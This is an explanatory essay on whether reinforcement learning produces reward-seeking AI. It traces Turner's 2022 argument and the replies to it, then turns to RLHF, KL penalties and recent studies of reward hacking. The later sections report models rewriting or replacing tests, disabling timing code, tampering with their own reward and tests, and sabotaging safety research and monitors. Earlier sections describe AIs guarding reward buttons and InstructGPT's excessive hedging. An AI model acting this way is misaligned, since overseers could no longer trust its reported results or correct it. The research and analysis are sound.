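Turner argues that training selects for many other things as strongly as it selects for wanting reward. This is a reply to the objection that training keeps whatever earns reward, so it should keep agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. CoinRun is an example, because reaching the right-hand end of the level always coincided with getting the coin during training.

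This reply is sound, but it leaves reward as one of the candidates. When asked why an agent would not start out thinking that putting trash away leads to reward, Turner asked why an agent working in a blue room would not think that it leads to seeing a blue wall. But the wall is blue in only one room, while reward comes with every success in every task. Turner concedes as much for an agent with a broad curriculum, such as one that both solves mazes and writes sonnets. If training covers a hundred tasks equally, it can strengthen thoughts about mazes in one episode out of a hundred, and thoughts about reward in all of them. But a disposition to follow instructions would also be useful in every episode, so breadth alone doesn't single out reward.

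The reply that was harder to answer came from Paul Christiano, whose work on human preferences had led to RLHF. He argued that an agent will come to prefer the task to the reward only if doing the task always earns the most reward in training, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought small gaps between the task and the reward would be everywhere. An AI that people rate can almost always get a slightly higher rating by working out which action they will rate highest. In each such case, an agent that aims at reward scores higher than one that aims at the task.

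Byrnes and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, answered that the order of events matters. Early in training, reward may match the task so closely that the agent comes to want the task done. If the agent is already fairly clever when the reward and the task start to differ, it may avoid the actions that would teach it to exploit the difference. Christiano's condition would then be too strong, because the task and the reward need to coincide only until the agent has a goal and the means to protect it. Nobody in the exchange could say how long that would take in a real training run.

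### The example of evolution

Turner's most quoted argument is that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism helps to pass on, but did not produce animals that try to maximize it. People use contraception, for example. So selecting for X does not imply that we will get an agent that pursues X.

Human evolution refutes the rule that an agent pursues whatever it was selected for, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the rule fails. Early humans could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an advanced AI may well understand its own training. The evolution analogy is also mixed up with a second one, about learning within a lifetime. Turner suggested that people acquire their values through something like reinforcement learning in the brain, and that they mostly end up caring about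 things such as friends and dogs rather than reward itself. Christiano found this weak evidence, since much else goes on in a human brain, and a fear of death or a wish for one's children to succeed doesn't look like the product of reinforcement. Turner granted that some people do value reward strongly, and that many who had to choose between pizza without the pleasure and the pleasure without pizza would take the pleasure. He called human beings the strongest remaining evidence for reward-seeking agents.

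### What real agents never try

Convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms end up with the optimal policy, also supported the old view. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes each value back to the situations that lead to it. In Turner's example, if taking cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value is passed back step by step until the policy tells you to go to the airport. People don't do this because the theorems assume a learner that has tried everything, which no person has done, and a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

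Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to capable agents in the real world "even in spirit". A small calculation supports him. Suppose cleaning earns 1, pressing the button earns 10, and the policy presses the button with a probability of one in 10,000 at each step. The average REINFORCE update, taken over everything the policy might do, makes pressing more likely. But in more than nine runs out of ten, the robot never presses the button in the first 1,000 steps, and every update in those runs makes pressing slightly less likely.

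This refutes the proof, but the prediction could still be true. Turner said he knew of no tight account of how training would produce a reward optimizer and asked to hear one. Wei Dai, who had warned Hutter about AIXI's evaluator in 2002, offered one in the comments. His account assumes that the agent receives its reward as part of its input. A curious agent will notice that this number varies with its actions, and may eventually consider whether it would be good to try to raise it. If it decides not to, a small change to its weights that reversed the decision would increase its expected reward, so training will tend to make that change.

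Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, replied that no update can reward the agent for answering yes if it never does so. Matthew Gray countered that a large network might slightly tend to care about reward from the start, and that updates would strengthen this tendency whenever it contributed to a rewarded action. Both are right about the mathematics, if Pope's claim is limited to the direct effect of sampled updates. They disagreed about what the network contains before training, and neither had any measurements of this.

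### Refusing the button

Turner's remaining argument applies Omohundro's point about agents protecting their goals to training. A robot that wants trash in the bin avoids pressing the button because it can foresee that doing so would make it want to press the button. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason, and that this is why most people stay away from drugs they expect to enjoy.

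The argument works for a robot that already has a goal other than reward and can foresee the effects of its training. Before then, training could teach it to press its reward button. Turner agreed that a robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could model the consequences. He expected concerns about the task to form before concerns about reward, but he gave up that reasoning for language models in 2025 because they know about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

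Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, described how the refusal might happen, with Turner's approval. In his story, an agent gets a reward of 1 for human approval and 0 otherwise. Its honest behaviour earns approval for a while, so it becomes inclined to honesty. When it grows able to deceive people, it sees that a successful deception would be reinforced and would change it, so it avoids deceiving anyone. Filan doubted this story because training on complicated tasks also rewards trying new things in case they turn out well, and that habit would push the agent towards testing a little manipulation.

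Jacob Cannell raised a different objection: an agent that can predict how a reward will change its weights can surely also predict the reward itself, and he expected an agent that plans with such predictions to pursue the reward. But an agent can predict a reward without wanting it, so Cannell's conclusion follows only if the agent chooses its plans by the reward they will bring.

Even if Turner is right, the button isn't safe from the AI. Pope noted that an AI with other goals would probably still want to control the button, to stop people from using it to change those goals. To an observer, an AI that guards the button for this reason looks much like one that seizes it for the reward.

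### Doing whatever scores well

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had published the most detailed case for the other side that same month, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagined a company that trains one model on a wide range of computer work, with people rating the results. The raters try to reward honest and useful behaviour, but they make mistakes, some of them predictable, and the model comes to understand both its training and its raters.

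Suppose raters judge 95 of every 100 tasks correctly, and on the other 5 they prefer an answer that looks good to one that is good. A model that always gives the good answer is rewarded on 95 tasks, while one that gives whatever answer the raters will prefer is rewarded on all 100. The updates on those 5 tasks favour the second policy, which Cotra called playing the training game. She argued that ordinary efforts to make the model behave well would mostly teach it to play this game better, because a rater who catches one kind of deception rewards the model for avoiding that kind and does nothing about the kinds that go undetected.

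Christiano made the same point against Turner in general terms. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to do better by choosing "actions that I expect would lead to reward" than by trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to select the first strategy over time.

This is a much better argument than the one from definition, because it gives a reason why training would favor pursuing reward over the alternatives. It also partly answers the point about red objects, which depended on reward never being separated from the things that accompany it. But it doesn't quite show that a model would be motivated by reward. A model could also score 100 if it tried to do the task and had learned a separate habit for each kind of mistake the raters make. It would differ from a reward-seeker when the raters made a new kind of mistake, which the reward-seeker could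 exploit at once. How much that advantage matters depends on how often new kinds of mistakes occur in training and how easily a network can learn the general policy, both of which Cotra could only estimate.

Turner objected that Cotra relied on the word "reward" when she predicted how the model would behave in new situations. The objection is partly fair, because in her main story the model generalizes from scoring well in training to securing its reward afterwards. But she also considered a model with some other aim, and argued that it too would have reason to score well while people could still retrain it and to resist them once they couldn't. Her forecast of a takeover therefore doesn't depend on the model seeking reward.

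### A learner inside the learner

The writer Gwern Branwen disputed the essay using the model-free methods to which Turner had limited it. In his example, an experimenter uses REINFORCE to train a simple network to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The network receives no input, and it learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one forever, which shows that reward shaped its behavior but is not something it pursues.

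A network with a memory can also receive the record of its past rewards. Suppose it is trained in the same way while the levers swap from time to time, and its weights are again frozen. After the next swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other. Its weights are fixed, so the change comes from a calculation that the network itself performs. Probability theory gives about the same number of pulls in some versions of the game. For example, if the good lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad one 25%, each pull without a reward triples the odds that the levers have swapped. If the probability of a swap starts at 1%, it is about 45% after four such pulls in a row and about 71% after five.

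REINFORCE does not plan and has no model of the levers, yet it has produced a network that behaves as if it had a model and used it to get reward. Gwern concluded that the simplicity of a training algorithm does not rule out that the systems it trains will pursue reward. The reverse also happens, since engineers often train a network that acts from habit to copy a planner because the network needs less computation.

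His example refutes any claim that model-free training *cannot* produce an agent that pursues reward. It doesn't show that the network with a memory is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the game has no task apart from the reward, so the network can never choose one over the other. The network might be using past rewards as clues to which lever is the right one. Michael Cohen's argument about agents that must discover the rules of many video games has the same gap.

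Systems designed to plan are a clearer exception. A commenter on Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* listed AIXI, tree search and AlphaGo-style agents as systems that directly maximize reward, and expected advanced AI to develop in that direction. Turner agreed with much of this. He had written in 2022 that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", but that this was irrelevant in practice because he knew of no real training process that approaches AIXI.

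The AlphaGo family is a less clear case than the list suggests. Byrnes pointed out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, looks ahead through possible moves but judges nearly all the positions it reaches with a learned estimate of how good they are. It uses the actual result only when the game is about to end. Strictly speaking, it pursues its own estimate. In Go, where it can play millions of games against itself, that estimate is close to the true chance of winning. An agent in an office can't explore everything or undo its mistakes, so its estimate may stay far from the true value.

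### Yudkowsky's list

Turner later cited Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) as an example of the reasoning he was attacking. He read it as assuming that reinforcement learning, by definition, produces systems that pursue reward. One passage does sound like that. Yudkowsky writes that current methods, so far as they work at all, can on paper only align a system with functions of its sense data and rewards. He adds that a powerful enough intelligence optimizing any such function would kill everyone and keep control of its reward button.

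But a few items earlier in the same list, Yudkowsky says that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that keeps pursuing that function in new surroundings. Like Turner, he gives the example that humans do not pursue genetic fitness. Across the two passages, Yudkowsky argues that training probably won't give an AI the goal of maximizing reward, and that if it did, the result would still be fatal. Turner's criticism applies to the second claim only if we read that claim as a forecast, but Yudkowsky wrote it as a conditional.

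Yudkowsky and Turner agreed on the premise that mattered most to Turner, that training an AI on an objective does not make that objective the AI's goal. Yudkowsky concluded that designers cannot choose an AI's goals, while Turner thought they could learn to shape its values by choosing what to reinforce and when.

### How much, and what to do about it

Some critics thought Turner's question had no yes-or-no answer. One compared it to asking whether gradient descent converges, which depends on the network, the data and the length of training. Ngo proposed separating the target of the algorithm from the target of the policy, and predicted that most reinforcement learning researchers would give sensible answers if asked that way.

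Turner's own forecast was also a matter of degree. He expected generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward". But even a weak interest in reward can determine what an agent does if reward is easy enough to get. Suppose a robot values each piece of trash in the bin at 1 and each press of the button at 0.2. Given a choice between one piece of trash and one press, it chooses the trash, so it passes Turner's test. But if a piece of trash takes ten steps and a press takes one, ten steps of cleaning are worth 1 and ten steps of pressing are worth 2. The robot will therefore press the button instead of cleaning, unless it foresees and dislikes what the presses will do to it.

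Turner concluded from the essay that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize" and instead ask how to grow good cognition inside an agent. Ngo thought better rewards were still worth having, because nobody needs a full theory of training to suspect that rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest. Turner agreed about obvious cases such as lying, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how rewards shape motives to say the same of more elaborate schemes, in which AI systems would help people judge what to reward.

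## How language-model training weakened the picture

Turner's 2022 essay and the replies to it were mostly about agents that learn from reward. By then, some of the most capable AI systems were language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to translate and to write essays and computer code through training that uses no reward.

### Predicting the next token

Engineers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. They divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The sentence "The robot emptied the bin" provides several predictions to train on, such as "robot" from "The" and "emptied" from "The robot". The loss on each prediction is −ln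 *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. This is the same loss used for the classifier that sorted trash from handwritten notes.

During pretraining, the network's guesses are not added to the text, so they can't affect which passage comes next or the way the program scores guesses. The network therefore gets no chance to practise anything like pressing a reward button. People use it to write only after pretraining, by repeatedly picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again.

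Pretraining pushes a network towards accurate probabilities, even for foolish or mistaken text. We could call a low loss a reward, but the best policy would still be to match how often each word occurs, rather than always to pick the most likely one. Suppose that a certain phrase is followed by "office" 70% of the time and by "kitchen" 30% of the time. An agent that earns 1 for each correct guess should always guess "office". The network's average loss, however, is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives "office" a probability of exactly 70%. Giving "office" 99% raises the loss to 1.39.

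The text also comes from many people who wanted different things. To predict it well, a network has to continue the speeches of both sides in a debate and the moves of both good and bad chess players. AIXI has one goal, which Hutter wrote into its formula, but a pretrained network can use the same weights to write as someone who wants a tax raised or as someone who wants it abolished, depending on how the text begins.

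### "Simulators"

The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, who was then working at the AI safety company Conjecture. It appeared in September 2022, about six weeks after Turner's. janus calls the network a *simulator* and the characters and processes in the text it produces *simulacra*, and compares the network to the laws of physics. A student who fails an exam obeys those laws, but nobody concludes that the laws have not mastered the course. Similarly, a character in a model's output may have a goal that the network does not have. Earlier writers had treated the trained policy and the agent as one thing, and janus thought they had not noticed that this was an assumption.

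janus argues that a model trained to predict can imitate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to its own limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, which brought the essay to a wider audience, explains how poorly this fits the older categories. In the 2010s, theorists had debated whether it would be safest to build an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. GPT-3 could imitate all of them and was none of them.

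janus argues against saving the older picture by treating the network as an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent, janus says, would try to make text easier to predict and would resist being switched off. There was no sign of either behavior, and nothing in pretraining would teach a network to act this way, because the training never scores the consequences of the network's outputs.

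The essay contrasts this with an image generator trained to fool a second network. It drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. It could do this because training scored pictures it had produced itself. A language model in pretraining has to predict whatever the next passage contains, however difficult.

Critics objected to the word "simulator". Yudkowsky argued that these networks are predictors, not imitators, and that prediction can be harder than what the original writer did. For example, a web page might show a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password. The writer started with the password, but a network reading from left to right would have to break the code to predict it. A later reviewer of the essay added that GPT-4 probably answers many questions by solving problems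 directly, without simulating a person. Defenders replied that janus had meant only that the text evolves token by token according to a rule the network has learned.

This dispute is about how the network works inside, and neither side holds that pretraining produces a reward maximizer. But the critics' arguments do weaken any reassurance that a model trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. janus did not offer that reassurance, and warned that a simulated agent could do real damage whether or not the network had any preference about the result. The essay also made its main claim conditional on the network having adopted the prediction objective it was trained for, and left open how to check this.

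### How reward came back

A pretrained model continues a text, which is often not what its user wants. When someone asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story. Researchers had tried RLHF, a method of learning from comparisons, on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017.

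About 40 contractors first wrote good responses to prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to predict these responses, using about 13,000 prompts. This step was still ordinary next-token training, without a reward.

For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons between pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. Its scores were a rough guide to those preferences, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time and, in a test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had not learned from.

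During the reinforcement learning that followed, the language model received one of about 31,000 prompts and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and PPO adjusted the language model's weights. The episode ended there, so a response could not affect which prompt came next. InstructGPT could only write one answer per episode, whereas the office robot could take many steps to drive to its reward button.

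The score also included a penalty for moving away from the model that had learned from the demonstrations. If π₀ is that model and π the one in training, a response *y* to a prompt *x* earned

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

with β set to 0.02. A response that had become 1,000 times as likely as before therefore lost about 0.14. The penalty was there because the reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that moves too far can end up exploiting them. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some pretraining updates, which restored most of the performance that the model had lost on standard tests.

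The training that followed pretraining took far less computing. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day. Training on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% as much as pretraining.

The effect on behaviour was much larger than that figure suggests. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and even a version with less than a hundredth as many weights was preferred to GPT-3. The model also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, both of which were rare in the fine-tuning data. The small share of computing shows that most of the model's knowledge came from elsewhere, but reward could still have changed the model's aims, since a little training might redirect a great deal of existing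 ability.

InstructGPT's tendency to hedge too much looks like a habit that reward had strengthened. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to reward it too.

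### What the penalty does

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy for this kind of training puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. A model asked for poems would write the same poem every time. The paper points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety.

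Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With the penalty included, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The prompt is left out to keep the formula short.) In words, the optimum is the base model with each response reweighted according to its reward. The proof is brief, because the whole objective can be rewritten as

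$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, so the result also applies to agents that take many steps.

Suppose that a base model gives a probability of 10% to an answer with a reward of 1, and 90% to an answer with a reward of 0. With β at 1, the reward multiplies the weight of the first answer by *e*, or about 2.72, and its new probability is

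$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.72}{0.1 \times 2.72 + 0.9} \approx 23\%$$

When β is 0.1, the multiplier is *e*<sup>10</sup> and the probability rises to about 99.96%. The last column of this table shows what happens to a much less likely answer, such as one that exploits an obscure flaw in the scoring, if it is the only answer with a reward of 1.

| β | Multiplier | Answer that starts at 10% | Answer that starts at one in a billion |
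|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | about 3 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 0.002% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The reward and the base model are the same in every row. How closely the optimal policy resembles a reward maximizer depends on the penalty strength β, which the engineers choose. With a strong penalty, the policy remains a slightly altered predictor of text, but with a weak one it gives the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, however improbable that answer was under the base model.

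This resemblance is in the outputs, and it can be produced without changing the model's motives. Suppose we filter the base model's answers without training it, keeping every answer with a reward of 1 and a random 37% of those with a reward of 0. The first answer then makes up 23% of what remains, exactly as it does after optimal training with β at 1. The filter cannot have given the model a desire for reward, because it did not change the weights. Training does change the weights, so it might also change what the model aims at, but we cannot tell from the percentages whether it has.

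The last row uses the β that Ouyang and colleagues chose. In their reward model, as in the one from 2017, a difference of 1 in reward means that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. At the optimum of the penalized reward, this modest preference would eliminate the other response almost completely. The result also depends on the length of training, because a real run can stop far short of the optimum. For InstructGPT, stopping short probably did more than the penalty to preserve variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance, and that PPO already limits how far the policy moves at each step.

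Korbak and colleagues go further, arguing that this kind of fine-tuning is better understood as updating a belief than as maximizing reward, because the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. They also note that reward without the penalty makes models repetitive, whereas some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. But they show that the penalized objective can also be written as the expected value of a modified reward, so both descriptions are mathematically valid, and neither establishes what a trained model is trying to do. They concede that the Bayesian description does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments.

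### The old arguments reconsidered

In March 2024 Turner used the success of language models to argue against earlier writing on AI risk. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which began as a memo for a retreat, claims that the field of AI alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". Turner was worried because lobbyists and researchers were by then asking officials in Washington for some policies that he thought rested on unsound arguments. He mainly criticized the *counting argument*, according to which a trained network will probably be deceptive because a large number of possible deceptive networks would also score well in training.

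Bostrom had dismissed reinforcement learning as a way to give machines good values because he thought it produces agents whose final goal is reward. Turner answered that methods based on reinforcement learning had become the best tools available for making AI systems behave well, and that GPT-4 as people knew it would not exist without RLHF. Researchers in the 1990s who wrote that reinforcement learning trains agents to maximize reward had not based that claim on studying what PPO does to a large language model. Turner thought later writers had mistaken a customary phrase for a discovery about trained networks.

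He was right about the phrase. The success of RLHF is weaker evidence, because it shows that reward can produce useful behaviour. A reward maximizer would also behave usefully as long as doing so earned the most reward.

Several people replied that Turner had changed the subject. Bostrom's passage is about programs that learn to evaluate situations, such as backgammon positions, whereas in RLHF people judge a model's answers and PPO adjusts the policy directly. Model-free methods like PPO are only one kind of reinforcement learning. One commenter thought DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, was much closer to what Bostrom had in mind, and objected to assuming that all future AI would resemble chatbots.

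The dispute over AlphaZero that arose after Turner's first essay now became more precise. A critic argued that AlphaZero's learned estimates of positions only save computing time. If the program searched far enough ahead, it would reach the ends of games, and the true results would replace any mistaken estimates. He pointed out that Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner said he would call a planning agent "reward-driven" if most of its success came from the search itself, and noted that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without searching. The critic is right about unlimited search, but a program that searches only a short way ahead can still lose a game because of a bad estimate.

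Another participant explained the old assumption more charitably. He recalled that by 2016 people in the field already described REINFORCE as a method that makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, so they understood the algorithm. The most admired systems of the time, including AlphaGo, contained a part that looked for the action with the highest estimated value, and it was reasonable to expect more powerful systems to work the same way. Other researchers studied optimal agents because these were easier to reason about, and gradually stopped noticing the difference between a policy optimized for reward and one that was optimal for it. This is one person's memory, but it fits the published work from AIXI to the theorems on power-seeking.

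Language models refuted the claim that a highly capable AI *must* be a reward maximizer. GPT-3 is a counterexample because its training used no reward. InstructGPT was trained with reward and answered questions without any sign of seeking reward for its own sake, but it is a less decisive counterexample because it had no way to take control of its reward and its episodes lasted for only a single response.

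This did not refute the claim that further training *could* produce a reward maximizer. Pretraining may even supply some of the knowledge such an agent would need, since a model that has read about reward and training does not have to discover them by accident. Turner thought it implausible that larger networks with pretraining and "light RLHF" would turn into schemers, but he excluded systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. He still worried that people would build ordinary models into such systems and give them large projects to carry out.

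A commenter asked Turner about models trained for a very long time on the results of their actions, until they learned to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. He agreed that this could be a very bad idea, writing, "You train for agency, you might well get agency", but he did not think disaster would follow by default.

The same commenter took "light" to mean training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, and doubted that the phrase still described GPT-4 or Claude 3, which had probably been rewarded for solving programming tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that the reward in the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 often comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests.

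## Whether outcome rewards make language models seek reward

The reasoning models that followed o1 learn largely from *outcome rewards*, which a program gives for a correct answer or passed tests. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of training. Typically the reward is 0 for every token until the response ends, when the program scores the complete response. Most methods in use adjust the policy directly, as REINFORCE does, so they belong to the class of algorithms that Turner's 2022 essay was about.

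Before reinforcement learning begins, these models have also been trained on text about rewards, graders and unit tests, and about fictional machines that seize control of their reward. The CoinRun agent could not have had this knowledge. In 2022 Quintin Pope objected that no update can reinforce reward-seeking in an agent that never seeks reward. But a language model can reason about its grader in the first episode, and if that reasoning leads to an action that scores well, the update can strengthen the reasoning.

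Reasoning models began to cheat on tests, and there are several possible explanations. The models may want reward, as some readers concluded. They may have learned a habit of gaming tests, with no interest in the reward itself. Or they may be imitating stories about AI in which clever machines cheat and deceive. These explanations can combine, for instance if training strengthens a role that a model first picked up from stories.

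### Cheating from the first step

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, with about 3 and 4 billion weights, on programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, before any update could have taught them to do this. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. After about 10 steps, the models switched to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed, and successful cheating soon dominated.

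The training method, GRPO, can explain much of this without a motive. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, takes the place of the return in the REINFORCE update. Suppose that the model makes eight attempts, that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and that exactly one attempt passes by cheating:

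| Honest passes | Failures | Advantage of the cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A lone cheating attempt therefore gets the strongest reinforcement when the model can't succeed honestly. The experiments fit this pattern. On easier problems, the larger model kept finding honest solutions and never went back to cheating, while the smaller one, which solved fewer problems, did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

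Wu and Tang also used pairs of sentences that differed in one concept to find directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to taking shortcuts, to deception and to awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction scored a cheating attempt above an honest one 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The other two tracked cheating less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent cheating mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, which suggests that they cheat out of habit rather than to get reward. This evidence against a reward motive is weaker than it appears, because the grading program scored honest attempts too, and a model that always had its grader in mind would show that awareness whether or not it cheated.

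### Cheating with no reward to collect

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes cheating by much larger models. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks, and in every run on one AI research task. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the software tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function on the research tasks. Asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that searched the scorer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and disabled the mechanism needed to time the program correctly.

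CoastRunners gave its boat agent no way of knowing what the designers intended, but o3 could often tell. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR changed the instructions and ran each version 20 times. The rates appear in MIRI's summary of the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
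|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The results show that o3's cheating was not simply due to the lack of an instruction against it. They don't establish that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse, because with 20 runs per instruction, the gap between 80% and 95% is only three runs.

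A high score in these evaluations earned the model no reward and did not change its weights. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar-looking tasks. In one group of tasks, it often wrote code to read answers that were not there. The lack of reward and the attempts to read missing answers both suggest that the model had a habit of gaming tests. They don't rule out a reward motive, since a reward-seeking model might mistake an evaluation for training or look for an answer key in case one existed.

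METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal answers. This suggests that they were aiming to satisfy the grader rather than acting out of a fixed habit, but it leaves open why they had that aim.

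### From cheating to sabotage

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether small acts of gaming lead to larger ones. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded it first for agreeing with users' political views and later for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward, which it had not encountered in training. It rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Turner later gave the count as 8 in about 33,000, which is close to the 7 trials in which the model also altered the tests.

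The increase from zero suggests that a habit of gaming can spread to new situations. The low rate counts against a strong reward motive, because a model that wanted reward above all and noticed the opportunity should have taken it far more often.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those methods. The model learned to cheat, and MIRI reports that it also deceived, disrupted monitors and sabotaged safety research far more often. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of runs. Later training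 on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

A narrow habit of gaming tests would not lead a model to sabotage safety research, because it had earned no reward for sabotage. Imitation explains the sabotage better, since a model that repeatedly does what it recognizes as cheating may come to act like the untrustworthy AI systems it has read about. The most effective remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, supports this explanation. The model still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed. The reward was the same with or without this instruction, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

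However, MIRI notes that researchers understand little about why this remedy works and that later work found gaps in it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that permission to cheat works by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what the grader rewards, which gives the model less reason to treat the grader's approval as a separate target.

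### Turner's reassessment

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether this cheating had refuted his essay. He answered that the cheating was specification gaming, whereas he had written about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He stood by his claims that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals. He still expected that training would not spontaneously produce a system that primarily pursues reward.

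He withdrew his argument that concern for reward would come too late in training to become an agent's main goal, because language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks a reward optimizer is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model may have learned from its training text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and then act that way because it considers itself a smart AI.

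Turner described the cheating observed so far as almost pure specification gaming, but some of METR's examples do not fit. On one task, o3 replaced the evaluator with code that reported success for every program, which is much closer to changing a reward function than to finding an odd solution. The small models in Wu and Tang's experiment tampered in a similar way with the tests that determined their actual reward. Neither case shows why the models did this, but cheating on a task and tampering with its score are harder to separate in practice than Turner suggested.

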